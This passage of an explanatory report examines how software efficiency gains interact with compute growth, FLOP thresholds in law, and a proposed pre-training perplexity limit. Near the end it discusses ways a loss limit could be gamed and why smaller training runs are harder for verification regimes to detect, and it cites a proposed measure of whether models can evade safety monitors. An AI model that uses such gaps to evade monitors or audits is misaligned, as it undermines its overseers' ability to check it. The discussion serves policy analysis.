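| 6-fold | 2.0 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |

If compute growth halves from 5-fold to 2.5-fold, software progress has to double from 3-fold to 6-fold to keep the same pace. If compute stops growing, software progress has to reach 15-fold.

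Compute growth may slow further because larger projects take longer to build. Using 2025 figures, Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times delay that to about 2035. Compute would then grow by an average of about 1.5-fold a year over the longer period, and software progress would have to rise from 3-fold to about 4.3-fold a year to compensate.

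Efficiency gains require no construction, so a developer can use them in its next training run. But slower hardware growth could also slow software progress, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and improvements that save more at larger scale would bring smaller gains. Reading across a row of the table therefore probably understates the delay.

Anthropic's recent models show how far AI can progress without very large training runs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress. But Anthropic's total spending on compute rose steeply over the same period, so the small final runs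 don't show that its research could have succeeded with a fixed stock of chips.

### Leaders and followers

If every developer can use an efficiency improvement, the gap between them stays the same. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year (G = 15), a company with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is about ten months behind, and it stays that far behind if both become twice as efficient. If the leader keeps a threefold gain secret, the lag grows by about five months.

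Followers benefit in another way, because each gain reduces the compute needed to reproduce capabilities that already exist. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and a company has only 10²⁴ available. With a fixed compute budget, the company has to wait 4.2 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or 2 years if it falls tenfold. If its budget also grows 2.5-fold a year, the waits fall to 2.3 and 1.4 years.

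The tenfold rate is plausible for followers that can distil stronger models, but improvements that help more at larger scales favour leaders. In Davidson's example, the same design gives a company training at 10²⁵ FLOP a gain of a factor of 4, and a company training at 10²⁰ FLOP a factor of only 1.1.

Security planners may care more about when many companies can afford a capability than about when it first appears, because a capability is much harder to contain once companies can reproduce it on a modest budget.

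### Legal thresholds in FLOP

Some laws require extra scrutiny of models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.

Software progress weakens a fixed compute threshold every year. With threefold progress a year, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP three years from now would match one that takes 2.7×10²⁷ FLOP today, or 10²⁹ FLOP with tenfold progress. To keep covering the same capabilities, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold by the same factor each year.

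Anthropic supported a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. The reduction would offset one year of tenfold efficiency gains or about two years of threefold gains. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks that the higher threshold can miss strong models and that relying on it alone left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its rivals because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

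Lowering the compute threshold doesn't make FLOP a better measure of capability. Llama 3 405B took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, so a 10²⁵ threshold would still cover an identical run long after models trained with less compute had surpassed the model it produced. Distillation causes the opposite error, because a student model can stay far below the threshold while learning abilities from a teacher far above it.

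Efficiency gains also make international AI agreements harder to verify. Plans to monitor large clusters assume that training a dangerous model requires one. At the speeds in the 100,000-chip example, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes about 36,000 H100s for 90 days, but a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes about 3,600, which are much easier to hide. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) considers Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and notes that the disclosed FLOP figures include post-training. The commenter Vladimir Nesov replies that McCandlish spoke only of "most" models, so the largest may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

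### Limits on perplexity

A limit based on results would automatically account for better training methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing such a limit on perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Perplexity measures how well a pre-trained model predicts text, and its logarithm is the loss.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal's central passage, in which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but cannot say what they will be. A log-perplexity of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.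 One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Halving the FLOP needed to reach a given loss doesn't help a developer get around a limit on loss, but it could let the developer train a much stronger model under a FLOP threshold. However, the limit on loss applies only to pre-training. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law research and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

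*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's main evidence, a comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of o1 and o3 with almost no change in loss. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone could lead companies to use smaller pre-trained models and heavier, possibly less safe, post-training.

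In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same pre-training loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the result holds for the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The estimated share of progress that would continue is 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The share could be higher in practice, because companies facing a limit would put more effort into post-training.

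Comparing companies would also require a common unit. A tokeniser that splits text into more pieces lowers the average loss per token without improving the model. If a passage has a total loss of 1,000, the average is 1.0 with 1,000 tokens and 0.8 with 1,250. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would put Anthropic's models closer to a simple limit on loss per token. Measuring loss per character on the same text would largely fix this.

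Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones or disagree about what counts as cheating.

Unused efficiency gains would also build up while the limit held. Suppose a limit stops a developer from training better models for a year, while its software still becomes three times as efficient. When the limit ends, the developer can use the threefold gain at once and recover about five of the twelve months. If the total computing power of its chips also grew fivefold, it could recover all twelve. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict algorithmic research as well, but they still support the proposal because the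 delay itself provides more time and developers might lift the limit gradually.

According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: how capable a model is after post-training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI has sped up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. A score taken after post-training would reflect efficiency gains from every stage of training, but it would have the same weaknesses as the benchmarks used to produce it.

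In late November, Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a 1.4-fold efficiency gain would offset the delay. That is about the largest gain that careful studies attribute to switching from AdamW to Muon.
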